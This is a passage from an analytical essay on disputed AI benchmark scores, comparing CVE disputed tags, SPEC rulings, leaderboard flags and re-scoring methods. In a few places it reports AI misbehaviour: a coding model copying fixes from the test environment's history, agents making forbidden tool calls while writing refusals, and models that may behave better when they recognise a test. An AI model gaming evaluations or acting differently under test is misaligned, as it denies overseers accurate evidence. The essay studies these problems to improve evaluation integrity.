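Sometimes the old score also becomes harder to find. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified and re-tested important models, whose scores improved significantly. Its default graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade. The changelog explains this, but someone checking a figure they quoted in January may not find it on the graph and could wrongly suspect they had miscopied it.

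A version number doesn't show whether an old score was wrong or merely out of date. Version 2 of FrontierMath means the old scores were unreliable, whereas version 5 of the Intelligence Index mostly means Artificial Analysis now wants to measure something else. A maintainer could make this clear by adding a sentence to the old results page that explains the reason for the new version and, if there were faults, how much they distorted the scores. Epoch AI had most of the material for such a sentence in its FrontierMath changelog, which lists how many problems it corrected and removed in each tier.

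## Labels that already mark a technical result as disputed or invalid

Some projects attach a warning to the doubtful result itself, which a new version number can't do. Most do so only after somebody has ruled that the result is faulty, so their labels work like corrections or retractions. Two labels that use the word "disputed" are closer to an expression of concern. One is a proposal from the Every Eval Ever repository for AI results, and the operators of a public list of software flaws have used the other for years.

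### A contested score in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever stores results from papers, leaderboards and test logs in a common format. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results. Anyone can submit a record, a program checks its format, and a core maintainer approves it. After that, nobody is allowed to change the result, because others may already have used it in an analysis.

Maintainers can still add annotations. If a record has a small error, such as a typo in an identifier, the correct version goes in as a new record, and the two records link to each other. If someone submitted a record by mistake or took it from faulty data, maintainers mark it "retracted" and give a brief reason. They delete nothing in either case. The "disputed" flag is for conflicts that the information in the records can't explain.

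Many conflicting scores don't need a flag. For example, two testers ran Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU and got 63.7 and 48.8 because they used different harnesses. Each record names its harness, so the repository keeps both as they are. This seems right, since a "disputed" label would suggest that at least one score was wrong.

*Every Eval Ever* works through a harder case, in which a contributor has copied an agent's score from a public leaderboard. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.) The agent's developers object that the leaderboard ran an outdated harness and that the current one gives lower scores. Another contributor wants to keep the original as the public record at the time. Both sides agree on the metadata, so adding more of it wouldn't help. The maintainers would keep the record, flag it, and invite the developers to submit a run with the current harness.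 If the two scores were 62% and 55% (invented numbers), the repository would end up with these records:

| | Original record | Developers' new record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | its own, unchanged | a new one |
| Source | `documentation` (copied from a leaderboard) | `evaluation_run` |
| Who ran the test | `third_party` | `first_party` |
| Harness | outdated version | current version |
| Score | 62% | 55% |
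| `additional_details` | "disputed", with a link to the discussion | nothing about the dispute |

The example is slightly odd because the developers are asking for a lower score. Most developers who complain will want a higher one, and the maintainers will have to judge whether the complaint is serious. COPE requires a concern to be substantial and credible before a journal publishes a notice. Every Eval Ever has no such requirement, so a developer could ask for a flag on any score it disliked, and the maintainers would have no rule to cite if they refused.

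The maintainers don't decide which of two valid runs is correct. This is sensible for a community project that can't rerun every contested test, and it should let them act quickly, because they only have to establish that people disagree.

The flag is in `additional_details`, an optional field for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. A program that builds a ranking from the repository could easily ignore that field and show its users 62% with no warning. NISO's tags for journals avoid this problem by giving an expression of concern a fixed form that software can look for. A reader who finds the flag must still open the discussion to learn who objected and why.

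The maintainers have also set no condition for removing the flag, though they would document the resolution in a changelog. In the agent example, they could reasonably remove the flag once the new run arrived, because readers would then have both scores and could see that the harnesses differed. If the developers never submitted a run, the flag might stay indefinitely.

All of this is a proposal. As of June 2026, nobody had disputed a contribution. The lack of disputes is weak evidence that the records are accurate, because a developer unhappy with a copied score would probably complain to the leaderboard that first published it.

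### The "disputed" tag on software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list catalogues publicly known security flaws in software and hardware. Nearly 500 organisations write its records, and many of them make the affected products. A company may therefore have to judge a complaint about a record that covers its own software, much as an AI developer judges complaints about its own system card.

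The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow anyone to dispute a vulnerability record. Typically, a researcher reports a flaw and the manufacturer replies that the software is working as intended. People can also object that a record contains too little information for others to reproduce the flaw, a familiar complaint about AI scores.

The CVE Program (2022) set out how to handle these disputes in its first policy on the subject. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a second version replaced it in July 2025. Under the 2022 policy, the objector sent written reasons to the organisation responsible for the record, which had to acknowledge them within three business days and decide within another five. The organisation could take longer if it told the parties, but if the extension exceeded 15 business days, the objector could go to the next level of the programme.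 There were up to three levels above the organisation, and the last, the Council of Roots, made the final decision if it chose to hear the case. These deadlines were far shorter than the ten months that journals typically took in Grey's sample, but organisations may not always have met them.

If the objection proves valid but the responsible organisation refuses to change the record, another body adds the "disputed" tag and explains why. The company that wrote the record therefore can't keep the warning off it, whereas an AI developer can keep such a warning off its own system card.

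However, under the 2022 policy this tag is added only after the appeals have ended, so readers get no warning while the complaint is under review, when an expression of concern would be most useful. The exception is a record that is tagged from the start because people agree that a bug exists but disagree about whether it is a security flaw. In most other cases the tag resembles the permanent notices in *Channels* and similar journals, because the procedure is over but nobody has established which side is right.

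The CVE Program has stricter rules than Every Eval Ever about what readers see. A "disputed" record must include an explanation, and members who display the record must show both the status and the explanation. Only members have to do this, so an outside company could still copy the record without the warning.

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE programme's board, counted disputed records for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). A rejected record is one the programme has withdrawn, for example because it describes a flaw that does not exist or duplicates another record.

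| Year in the record's number | All records | Still disputed in January 2026 | Disputed, then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

About 0.3% of the records were still disputed. Over the three years, the programme rejected 117 of the 468 disputed records in the table, or 25%. The true rate is probably lower, because Beardsley's count leaves out disputes that ended with the tag being removed and the record staying. The measured rate also varies, from 12% for 2023 to 44% for 2024. Still, the tag doesn't mean that a record is about to be rejected. Beardsley interprets it as a sign that people disagree, and suggests that disputes may be rare either because most records are sound or because objecting is too much trouble. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

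A disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast episode with three board members. At its October 2025 meeting, the CVE Board (2025) discussed the problem of "permanently disputed records" and asked a working group to list every open one, which suggests that the programme had no ready list. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions. Others preferred to show both sides and let users decide for their own circumstances.

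I think the case for showing both sides is better when users' circumstances really do change the answer.

A flaw that needs physical access to a machine may matter in a shared office but hardly at all in a locked server room. Showing both sides is less useful when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether a model was trained on the test data.

The CVE Board has also considered a signal, separate from the "disputed" tag, to show whether anyone has validated a record. It could stop readers from mistaking an unexamined record for a confirmed one. The programme already makes a similar distinction for individual products, which a record can list as "unknown" if someone suspects that the flaw affects them but nobody has investigated.

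### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes tests of computer speed, and its members include competing manufacturers. In 2024 it added a critical note to thousands of published results for its CPU 2017 benchmark. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* explained the change, and the site's follow-up a day later, *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, raised the count to more than 2,500.

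All of these results used an Intel compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. SPEC ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of one test's code and data to speed up that test, through a change with "narrow applicability". This is similar to contamination in AI. The measured speed was real but poorly predicted how fast the computer would run other programs.

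The effect on the overall score was much smaller than on the one test. SPEC calculates the overall score as a geometric mean, which for a suite of ten tests is the tenth root of the product of their scores. If the compiler made one of the ten 50% faster, the overall score would rise by about 4% (1.5^(1/10) ≈ 1.041). That could still change which of two similar computers ranks higher.

SPEC left the results online. On a result page from March 2023, SPEC (2023) puts the note under "Compiler Notes", among details of the firmware and power settings. The note specifies which test the ruling concerns, so a careful reader can disregard that test and use the others, but someone who copies only the overall score will miss it. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* made the criticism sound broader than it was by reporting that the note marked the results as invalid.

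According to TechSpot, the ruling followed an internal audit, so the note announces a decision, and buyers who consulted the results during the audit had no warning. A fault in one compiler affected about 2,600 results, and SPEC could mark each of them because it hosted them all. The maintainers of MMLU can't mark scores that appear in developers' launch posts.

### Objections from competitors

SPEC members can also check each other's claims. If a company with a licence for CPU 2017 publishes a score without marking it as an estimate, any SPEC member can ask for the raw files from the run. The company must give them to all interested members within ten working days, and the contents become public. Any member can then ask a SPEC subcommittee to review the result.

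In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000. A competitor examines the files, finds that the company needed 50 chips, and advertises its own machine, which scores 999 with 25. The missing chip count is enough to change how buyers judge the first score, even if nobody rules that score wrong. A similar disclosure rule would have helped in the argument over xAI's Grok 3 chart, because readers didn't know how much computing each model had used. SPEC can impose its rule because companies accept it when they license the benchmark.

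Companies that submit results to MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, inspect one another's entries before publication and can object to them. This works for an organised round of submissions with a fixed publication date, but less well for AI model launches, where the developer chooses when to publish its scores and competitors first see them when everyone else does.

SPEC's graphics groups keep a public list, the *Non-Compliant Results History*, of results that they have ruled non-compliant. It gives the vendor, system and publication date, and puts an asterisk beside any result that the submitter reported voluntarily. IBM has asterisks for results on a ThinkPad laptop from April 2002. The asterisk gives companies some credit for reporting their own non-compliant results. The consortium behind Soofi S could have benefited from a similar mark.

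SPEC's rule for estimates also addresses the problem of copied numbers. Companies must put "est." or "estimated" next to every estimated speed score, and a footnote isn't enough. The word must be plainly visible in graphs. SPEC's example of what not to do is a poster three metres wide with small light-grey markings on a dark-grey background. The same approach would work for disputed results, with developers required to write "disputed" beside any disputed score they quote.

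### Revoked certificates on Mizan

Mizan is a leaderboard for language models on Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi civic life. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe how they withdrew two of its results. Each published run is a dated record that nobody may overwrite, with a certificate containing a SHA-256 fingerprint, a short code computed from the data that would differ after practically any change to it. Anyone can use a public page to confirm that a score is the one originally published.

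The two faulty runs had near-zero scores on one of the leaderboard's two tracks, standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic, though one of the models scored well on the other track. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, so a near-zero score suggested that the model's answers had never reached the scoring program. Alseelawi and Aljumaily publicly retracted both runs, revoked the certificates and tested the models again. The verification page still shows the old certificates, marked as revoked.

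This is a good way to handle a settled error, but no outsider had objected and the team had already reached its conclusion. Both faulty runs had valid certificates until the team revoked them, because a fingerprint proves only that a score hasn't changed since publication. The fault was also unusually easy to spot. If a bad connection had lost a tenth of a model's answers, the score would have looked like that of a slightly weaker model.

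Alseelawi and Aljumaily also distinguished failed runs from bad performance. They repeated a question when the connection failed or the answer came back empty, but counted a consistent refusal as a wrong answer and reported it separately. Other testers might reasonably treat refusals differently, as the disagreement over Claude Fable 5's GPQA score showed. But because the rule applied to every model, a developer couldn't easily claim that Mizan had singled out its model.

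Alseelawi and Aljumaily reran every model after improving their software. The new results superseded the old ones, which remain on record. The two authors retract a run only if the measurement itself failed, so readers can tell from the label whether an old score was faulty or was sound but has been replaced.

### Flags on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, now closed, ranked models that anyone could download. The company ran all the tests on its own computers, so developers could not misreport scores. Users could still suspect that a model had trained on the test questions or was somebody else's under a new name, and Hugging Face's *FAQ* gives both as reasons for flagging a model.

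Users reported a model by opening a public discussion. If the leaderboard's staff agreed, they added "Flagged" to the model's name, with a link to the discussion, and advised readers that they should probably ignore the model. Staff kept the list of flagged models by hand because an automatic system would have let people flag their competitors. Staff could therefore reject bad complaints, but some users found them slow to act on good ones.

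According to Hugging Face, a developer who thought a flag was wrong could open a discussion and defend the model. The flag could therefore appear before the developer had responded, as an expression of concern can. But the flag told readers to ignore the model, which is much closer to a verdict, and it left the developer to prove innocence, which is hard in contamination cases without publishing the training data. The label "Flagged" also covered both contamination and missing attribution, though a model copied without credit can have an accurate score.

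A label such as "contamination alleged, developer not yet heard" would have been fairer and taken little more work. Readers would also have known what the discussion was about before they opened it.

### Gaps that Evaluation Cards displays

Evaluation Cards, the project that Reuel and colleagues describe, adds warnings without requiring a complaint. Its software takes results from Every Eval Ever and other sources and checks whether a report includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of it agree. The results stay visible, and a developer can clear a warning about missing settings by publishing them. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, also provides a way to report a wrong number in each record.

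Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers almost none. Warnings about missing settings are useful to someone trying to repeat a particular test, but they don't help an ordinary reader decide which scores to distrust, because nearly all scores have them. A missing setting is also a different problem from a credible reason to think the score is wrong.

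The comparison between reports is more promising. If two organisations publish scores for the same model that differ by more than 5%, the software can show the gap even if neither has complained. It attaches the warning to that model's score on that measure, so other models on the same benchmark are unaffected. This works only for the few results that have a second report, but it would give Every Eval Ever's maintainers a list of conflicts to investigate. They could then reserve the "disputed" flag for conflicts that the harness and settings don't explain.

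## Why outsiders often cannot settle a dispute over a model's result

Software such as Evaluation Cards can show that two published scores disagree, but somebody still has to find out why. An outsider can rescore the model's saved answers, rerun the same test, or test the claim another way.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What may block it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring saved answers | The answers, the answer key and the scoring rule | The developer published only the score, or the questions are private | Whether another run would go the same way |
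| Running the test again | The same model version, questions, harness and settings | Closed weights, a retired or unreleased version, private questions, undisclosed settings, cost | Whether the questions are sound, or the model had already seen them |
| Testing the claim another way | Access to the model, and a different test of the same ability | A retired or unreleased version, cost, a model that behaves differently under test | Whether the original score was accurate |

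A careful check can leave a dispute unresolved if it doesn't address the complaint. Anyone who reran GPQA Diamond on Soofi S would probably have got a score close to the published one, but would have learned nothing about the leaked questions.

### Scoring the saved answers again

Re-scoring is the easiest check and needs no access to the model. A harness can save each answer and, for an agent, every tool call and its result. Anyone with these records and the answer key can apply the scoring rule again or try a different one. Chance has almost no effect on the new score, because the answers don't change.

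*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) re-scored published outputs from several benchmarks. On GPQA, changing how answers were extracted moved the result by only one percentage point. The scoring method mattered far more for agents. On τ-bench, which tests tool use, the choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions, the same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if they had to beat the median entry, but 13.3% if they had to win a gold medal.

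This kind of check can also measure how much of a gap comes from a scoring convention. Two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o scored 15.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. One had submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other for 4. Leaving out the missing submissions cut the gap to 13.3 points, so counting them explained 2.3 points of the gap, and differences between the agents presumably explained most of the rest.

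Saved records can even overturn a safety conclusion. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the released data of GAP, a benchmark that checks whether agents refuse harmful requests in their written replies. Of 4,855 replies that looked safe, 1,002 (about 21%) came with a forbidden tool call, and in nearly all of those cases the model had written a refusal. They found this without rerunning a model because the records happened to include the tool calls.

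Records this complete are unusual. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs alongside the score. Most public releases of agent results include only the final outputs. Developers may have good reasons not to publish the rest, such as keeping test questions private, but these reasons are much weaker when only one outsider would see the records, in confidence.

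### How far two runs can differ by chance

An outsider who reruns a test will rarely get the same score, so the size of the gap matters. If a model scores *p* on *n* questions, the standard error (SE), roughly the typical size of the chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. To compare two independent runs, statisticians divide the gap between their scores by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and they usually take a result above about 2 as too large to put down to chance.

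For example, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). For single runs, the standard errors at those two scores are about 3.1 and 2.8 points, so the six-point gap is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference (6/4.2). If a developer published 80% and a critic got 74%, a single run each on a test this small couldn't establish that either had done anything wrong.

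The smaller the gap between two scores, the more questions are needed to confirm it. When scores are near 50%, a 15-point gap reaches the threshold of 2 with about 90 questions in each run, but a 2-point gap needs about 5,000. Even if everyone is honest, many disputes over which leading model is ahead therefore can't be settled this way on GPQA Diamond.

### Eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

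Developers' published scores on this benchmark mostly agree with Epoch AI's own measurements. Epoch AI compared the two for one leading model from each of eight developers. The last column below divides each gap by the combined standard error, using 198 questions for the published score and Epoch AI's stated error for its own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in combined standard errors |
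|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 0.61 |

Epoch AI divided the gaps by only its own error, which gives values of up to 1, and also found none of them significant. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Even Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant gap, although Meta had entered a different version of that model on LMArena.

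I think this conclusion is roughly right, but the test is more forgiving than it looks.

The formula treats the two runs as independent, but both used the same 198 questions, and a question that is hard for a model in one run will usually be hard in the next. There is a hint of this in the table, where none of the eight gaps exceeds 0.67. If the runs were independent, about half the gaps should exceed it, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 250 (0.5⁸). The real chance variation is probably smaller than the formula suggests, so a gap that the formula attributes to chance may be a real difference. Comparing the two runs question by question would be a more sensitive test, but it requires both sides' saved answers.

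Developers' scores may also be slightly high. Excluding Mistral's figure, which came from an outside tester whose result the company endorsed, six of the remaining seven are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average about a point higher. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, six or more of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers choose mildly favourable settings. The comparison also covers only one model per developer, on a benchmark that is unusually easy to run. If a model had trained on the questions, both parties would get the same inflated score, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

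### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Chance can't explain every gap. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, the figure given in Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. Other models solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. On those numbers:

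- OpenAI's standard error is √(0.252 × 0.748/180) ≈ 0.032.
- Epoch AI's is √(0.10 × 0.90/290) ≈ 0.018.
- The combined standard error is √(0.032² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.037.
- The gap is 0.152/0.037 ≈ 4.1 combined standard errors.

Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 20,000 comparisons. The figure of 180 problems is a little uncertain, because 25.2% of 180 is not a whole number. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set. But even with only 100 problems, the gap would still be more than three combined standard errors.

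Both scores may be correct, because the two organisations tested different models. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the December preview and had less computing power for each question, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize tested both models on the same 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview scored 76% on its low setting and 88% on its high one, while the released model scored 41% on low and 53% on medium. The drop from 76% to 53% is about 3.5 combined standard errors. Training may explain some of the drop, since OpenAI trained the preview on part of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model on it directly.

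The conditions differed too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in December that the company got its score with "aggressive test-time compute settings", and BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's published results that month included a lower figure matching Epoch AI's 10%. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. (Both scores come from the old FrontierMath questions, many of which later turned out to be faulty.)

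Crouse concluded that readers should look closely at version numbers, which is good advice, but OpenAI had called both models o3. ARC Prize handled the problem well. When the new model came out, it added a dated note to the top of its December article, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), warning that the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

These explanations make the 25.2% plausible without confirming it. Outsiders can't run the preview, because OpenAI never released it, and they can't get most of the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the score, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. Epoch AI has now made twelve problems public, but a score on twelve problems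 can have a standard error of 14 points.

Re-scoring would have been much easier. Epoch AI has the answer key, so it could have checked the 25.2% without running any model if OpenAI had shown it the preview's saved answers from December. It would still have had to rely on OpenAI's account of the computing power used to produce them.

Some critics worried instead that OpenAI had access to most of the questions and solutions. Epoch AI responded by preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had benefited from the other solutions should do worse on these 50. However, for a model scoring around 25%, scores on the 50 withheld problems and 250 others would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The withheld set could therefore expose heavy cheating but would probably miss a modest advantage.

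### When nothing is secret

Repeat runs can disagree badly even when the model and the questions are public. In one of the field's best-known examples, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one run and 48.8 in another. The test has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, and the gap is roughly 25 times the combined error. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the prompts and in how the software extracted the answers. They credit the higher score to evaluation code from Berkeley, whereas *Every Eval Ever* credits it to HELM, a harness from Stanford, though both papers are about keeping better records of evaluations.

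*Every Eval Ever* also tried to repeat published results under nearly ideal conditions, using HELM, whose maintainers publish their test recipes and the score for each question. It ran three small open models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, making 42 comparisons, and could match its questions to the published ones in 39 of them. The scores still differed in some of these. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores agreed. Some disagreement is normal on that test because its recipe makes the answers partly random. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each question, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is about 92% when *p* is 4%.

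All three failures involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark that uses pairs of product listings. The published run and the new one each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, drawn from the same files with the same random seed, but they had no questions in common. The team traced this to a different version of pandas, a software library for handling tables. It had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs.

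In another case the published result seems to have been the misleading one. A model called Pythia officially scored zero on a reasoning test because its answers began with a line break. The harness treated the line break as the end of the answer, so the harness was grading blanks. In the team's run the answers weren't blank, and the model scored low but above zero. The saved answers made the cause easy to find, and the two scores alone would not have shown it.

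Most results come with far less information. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, the temperature is missing in 93.9% of cases and the limit on answer length in 95.6%. In the Every Eval Ever repository, 98% of results don't identify the platform that ran the model. This matters because, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, the company hosting the model is the largest source of variation, especially for open models. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article in The Decoder, includes a chart from the newsletter in which GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, scores around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Epoch AI counted connection errors as wrong answers in this experiment, so part of the difference reflects unreliable service. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that people who follow the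 recommended settings often get scores noticeably different from those on the model card.

### What a repeat costs

Cost is a minor obstacle to checking a result on a multiple-choice test. Researchers have cut MMLU to 100 well-chosen questions while keeping the error to about 2%, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is accurate enough to investigate a 15-point gap.

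Evaluating agents costs far more because each task can take many steps. One run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on a single round of tests covering nine models and nine benchmarks, and running that round eight times would cost about $320,000. These sums are small for a leading AI company but can be prohibitive for the academics and journalists who might want to check its claims.

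Agent scores also depend more on the setup. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. An outsider could spend thousands of dollars repeating an evaluation, and the developer could then say, perhaps correctly, that the outsider had used the wrong scaffold.

### Testing the claim another way

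Repeating an evaluation exactly sometimes reproduces its fault. The Decoder describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including later fixes, and the model had copied solutions from it. Anyone who reran the test in the same environment would have confirmed the score. New programming tasks would have been a better test of the model's ability.

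Outsiders who have access to the model can run a different test without the developer's questions or settings, but a conflicting result is open to interpretation. If a model does well on the developer's coding benchmark but badly on an outsider's, the developer can reply that the second test measures something else. ARC Prize's puzzle results, for example, are good evidence that the released o3 was weaker than the preview, but they can't show what either model should score on mathematics.

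Outsiders also have few shared benchmarks on which to compare models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one model's announcement. The figures cover only what companies chose to advertise, so other people may have run some of the same tests. But a reader who sees a score of 70% on a benchmark that nobody else reports has no way to judge whether it is good.

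Longer technical reports aren't much better in this respect. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different.

Outsiders can refute a safety claim more easily than they can confirm it, because failed attempts can't rule out a later success. If a developer states that its model cannot produce instructions for a weapon, one verified set of instructions from the model disproves the claim, whichever harness the outsider used. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better during one, the developer's run, the outsider's repeat and a completely new test might all agree and all be wrong. Records from ordinary use could help, but the developer usually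 holds them, and they contain its customers' private conversations.

### Whether journal studies are easier to check

Expressions of concern could suit disputes over an unreleased OpenAI model even though nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Many published studies are never repeated either, and journal editors seldom wait for a repeat before acting. In the cases described earlier, they acted on duplicated images, lost patient files and doubts about peer review. *Nature*'s note on Google's chip-design paper did follow a re-test, and the two sides then argued for years about whether the critics had run the method properly.

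An expression of concern requires much less than a replication. Under COPE's criteria, a credible doubt is enough if the authors can't promptly supply the missing information, though someone has to request the data and investigate. For an AI score, the data are mainly the saved answers and settings, which should be easier to produce than the decades-old images and paper files that some journal authors had lost. If Epoch AI had asked for o3's December answers and OpenAI had declined to provide them, a notice of the refusal would have been accurate and useful, and writing it would not have required access to the preview.

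Results from open-weight models can be easier to recheck than those from a clinical trial. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can put the same questions to the same model years later, as Every Eval Ever did. Doctors can't give the same patients the same treatment again under the original conditions, and a second trial with new patients may give a different result even if the first was sound.

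The objection is stronger for closed models. A study of mice usually supports a claim about mice in general, so other laboratories can test it on their own animals even if the original data are lost. A score for the o3 preview is a claim about one product that OpenAI controls. If the company withdraws a model and keeps no records, the claim may become impossible to check. Journals also deal with lost data, but in those cases the authors don't own what they studied.

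Inspection can also damage an AI test, because a private benchmark loses much of its value if its questions reach a developer's training data. Inspecting a study rarely does this kind of damage, since trial data are just as useful after an investigator has read them. Confidential review would reduce the risk to benchmarks, but the public would have to trust a reviewer whose evidence it can't see.

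The most important remaining difference is who can demand an answer. A journal editor can ask authors for their data and warn readers if they don't provide it, and a university can investigate its own staff. An outsider who doubts an AI developer's score can ask for the model's saved answers, but the developer can refuse, and nobody is responsible for telling readers about the refusal.

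## Who could issue a notice about an AI result

Three parties with different interests usually handle a complaint about a journal article. The authors answer it, the editor decides what to tell readers, and the authors' university investigates any suspected misconduct. A developer that publishes its own model card does all of this itself. It wrote the claim, owns the page, and holds the model's saved answers, which could show whether the claim is right.

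The lack of somebody willing to publish a notice probably weakens the comparison with journals more than the difficulty of repeating AI tests does, because a notice doesn't require a repeat test. A developer with a new model has good reasons not to publish one. A warning could drive away customers in the few weeks when the model gets most attention, and few people will notice if the developer stays silent.

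Journals aren't perfectly independent either. Universities investigate their own staff, publishers make money from papers, and editors are often slow to act. But authors have a reason to answer an editor's questions, because a paper is worth much less to them once the journal has retracted it. OpenAI, by contrast, can keep a chart on its own website without anyone's approval.

Developers sometimes act against their own interests. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts within a day, and the Soofi consortium removed its GPQA scores, but both had already concluded that they were wrong. A developer that issues an expression of concern admits that a result may be wrong before finding out whether it is. None of the developers in the disputes described earlier did this after a complaint.

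### Comparing the possible issuers

| Possible issuer | Independence from the developer | Access to evidence | Control over the page readers see | Exposure to legal threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete | Complete, for its own pages | Low, though customers or investors could use the notice against it |
| Model-hosting site | Moderate | Good for open models, poor for closed ones | The model's page on that site | Moderate |
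| Benchmark maintainer | Depends on its funding | The questions, the answer key and its own runs | The benchmark's page and leaderboard | Moderate |
| Results repository | Usually high | Only what contributors submit | Its own records | High for its budget |
| Outside evaluator | Depends on its contracts | Its own runs, sometimes with early access | Its own reports | High, and it can also lose access |
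| Government institute | High, but it may need the developer's cooperation | Often good, but confidential | Its own reports | Low |
| Regulator | High | It may be able to demand evidence | Its own website | Low, though developers can appeal |

For benchmark scores, the maintainer is the nearest equivalent to a journal editor. It has the answer key, can often rerun the test, and can label a score on its own leaderboard without asking the developer. A maintainer could also set up something like an editorial board to hear complaints about scores, which would keep decisions about them away from staff who negotiate with funders. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a board of mathematicians that reviews the mathematical interest of problems proposed for a collection of unsolved problems, though that board doesn't hear complaints about scores.

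A hosting site such as Hugging Face could put a warning above the developer's model card. In the Soofi case, the warning would have reached everyone who went to the model's page to download it. This would not work for models available only through the developer's own service, which include most of the strongest ones.

The results repository Every Eval Ever does not rule on which of two valid runs is correct, so it is better placed to report a dispute than to investigate one. Outside evaluators can investigate, but they often depend on the developer for access. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and an evaluator in that position would find it hard to publish a warning that OpenAI opposed. Government institutes have a milder form of the same problem when they test unreleased models by agreement.

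Safety claims are the hardest case because they usually appear in a system card, which has no maintainer and which only the developer can edit. A regulator may be able to get the evidence, but it would probably act slowly, and a government can have its own reasons to favour or punish a company.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A maintainer can have a conflict of interest that readers don't know about. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score of about 25%.

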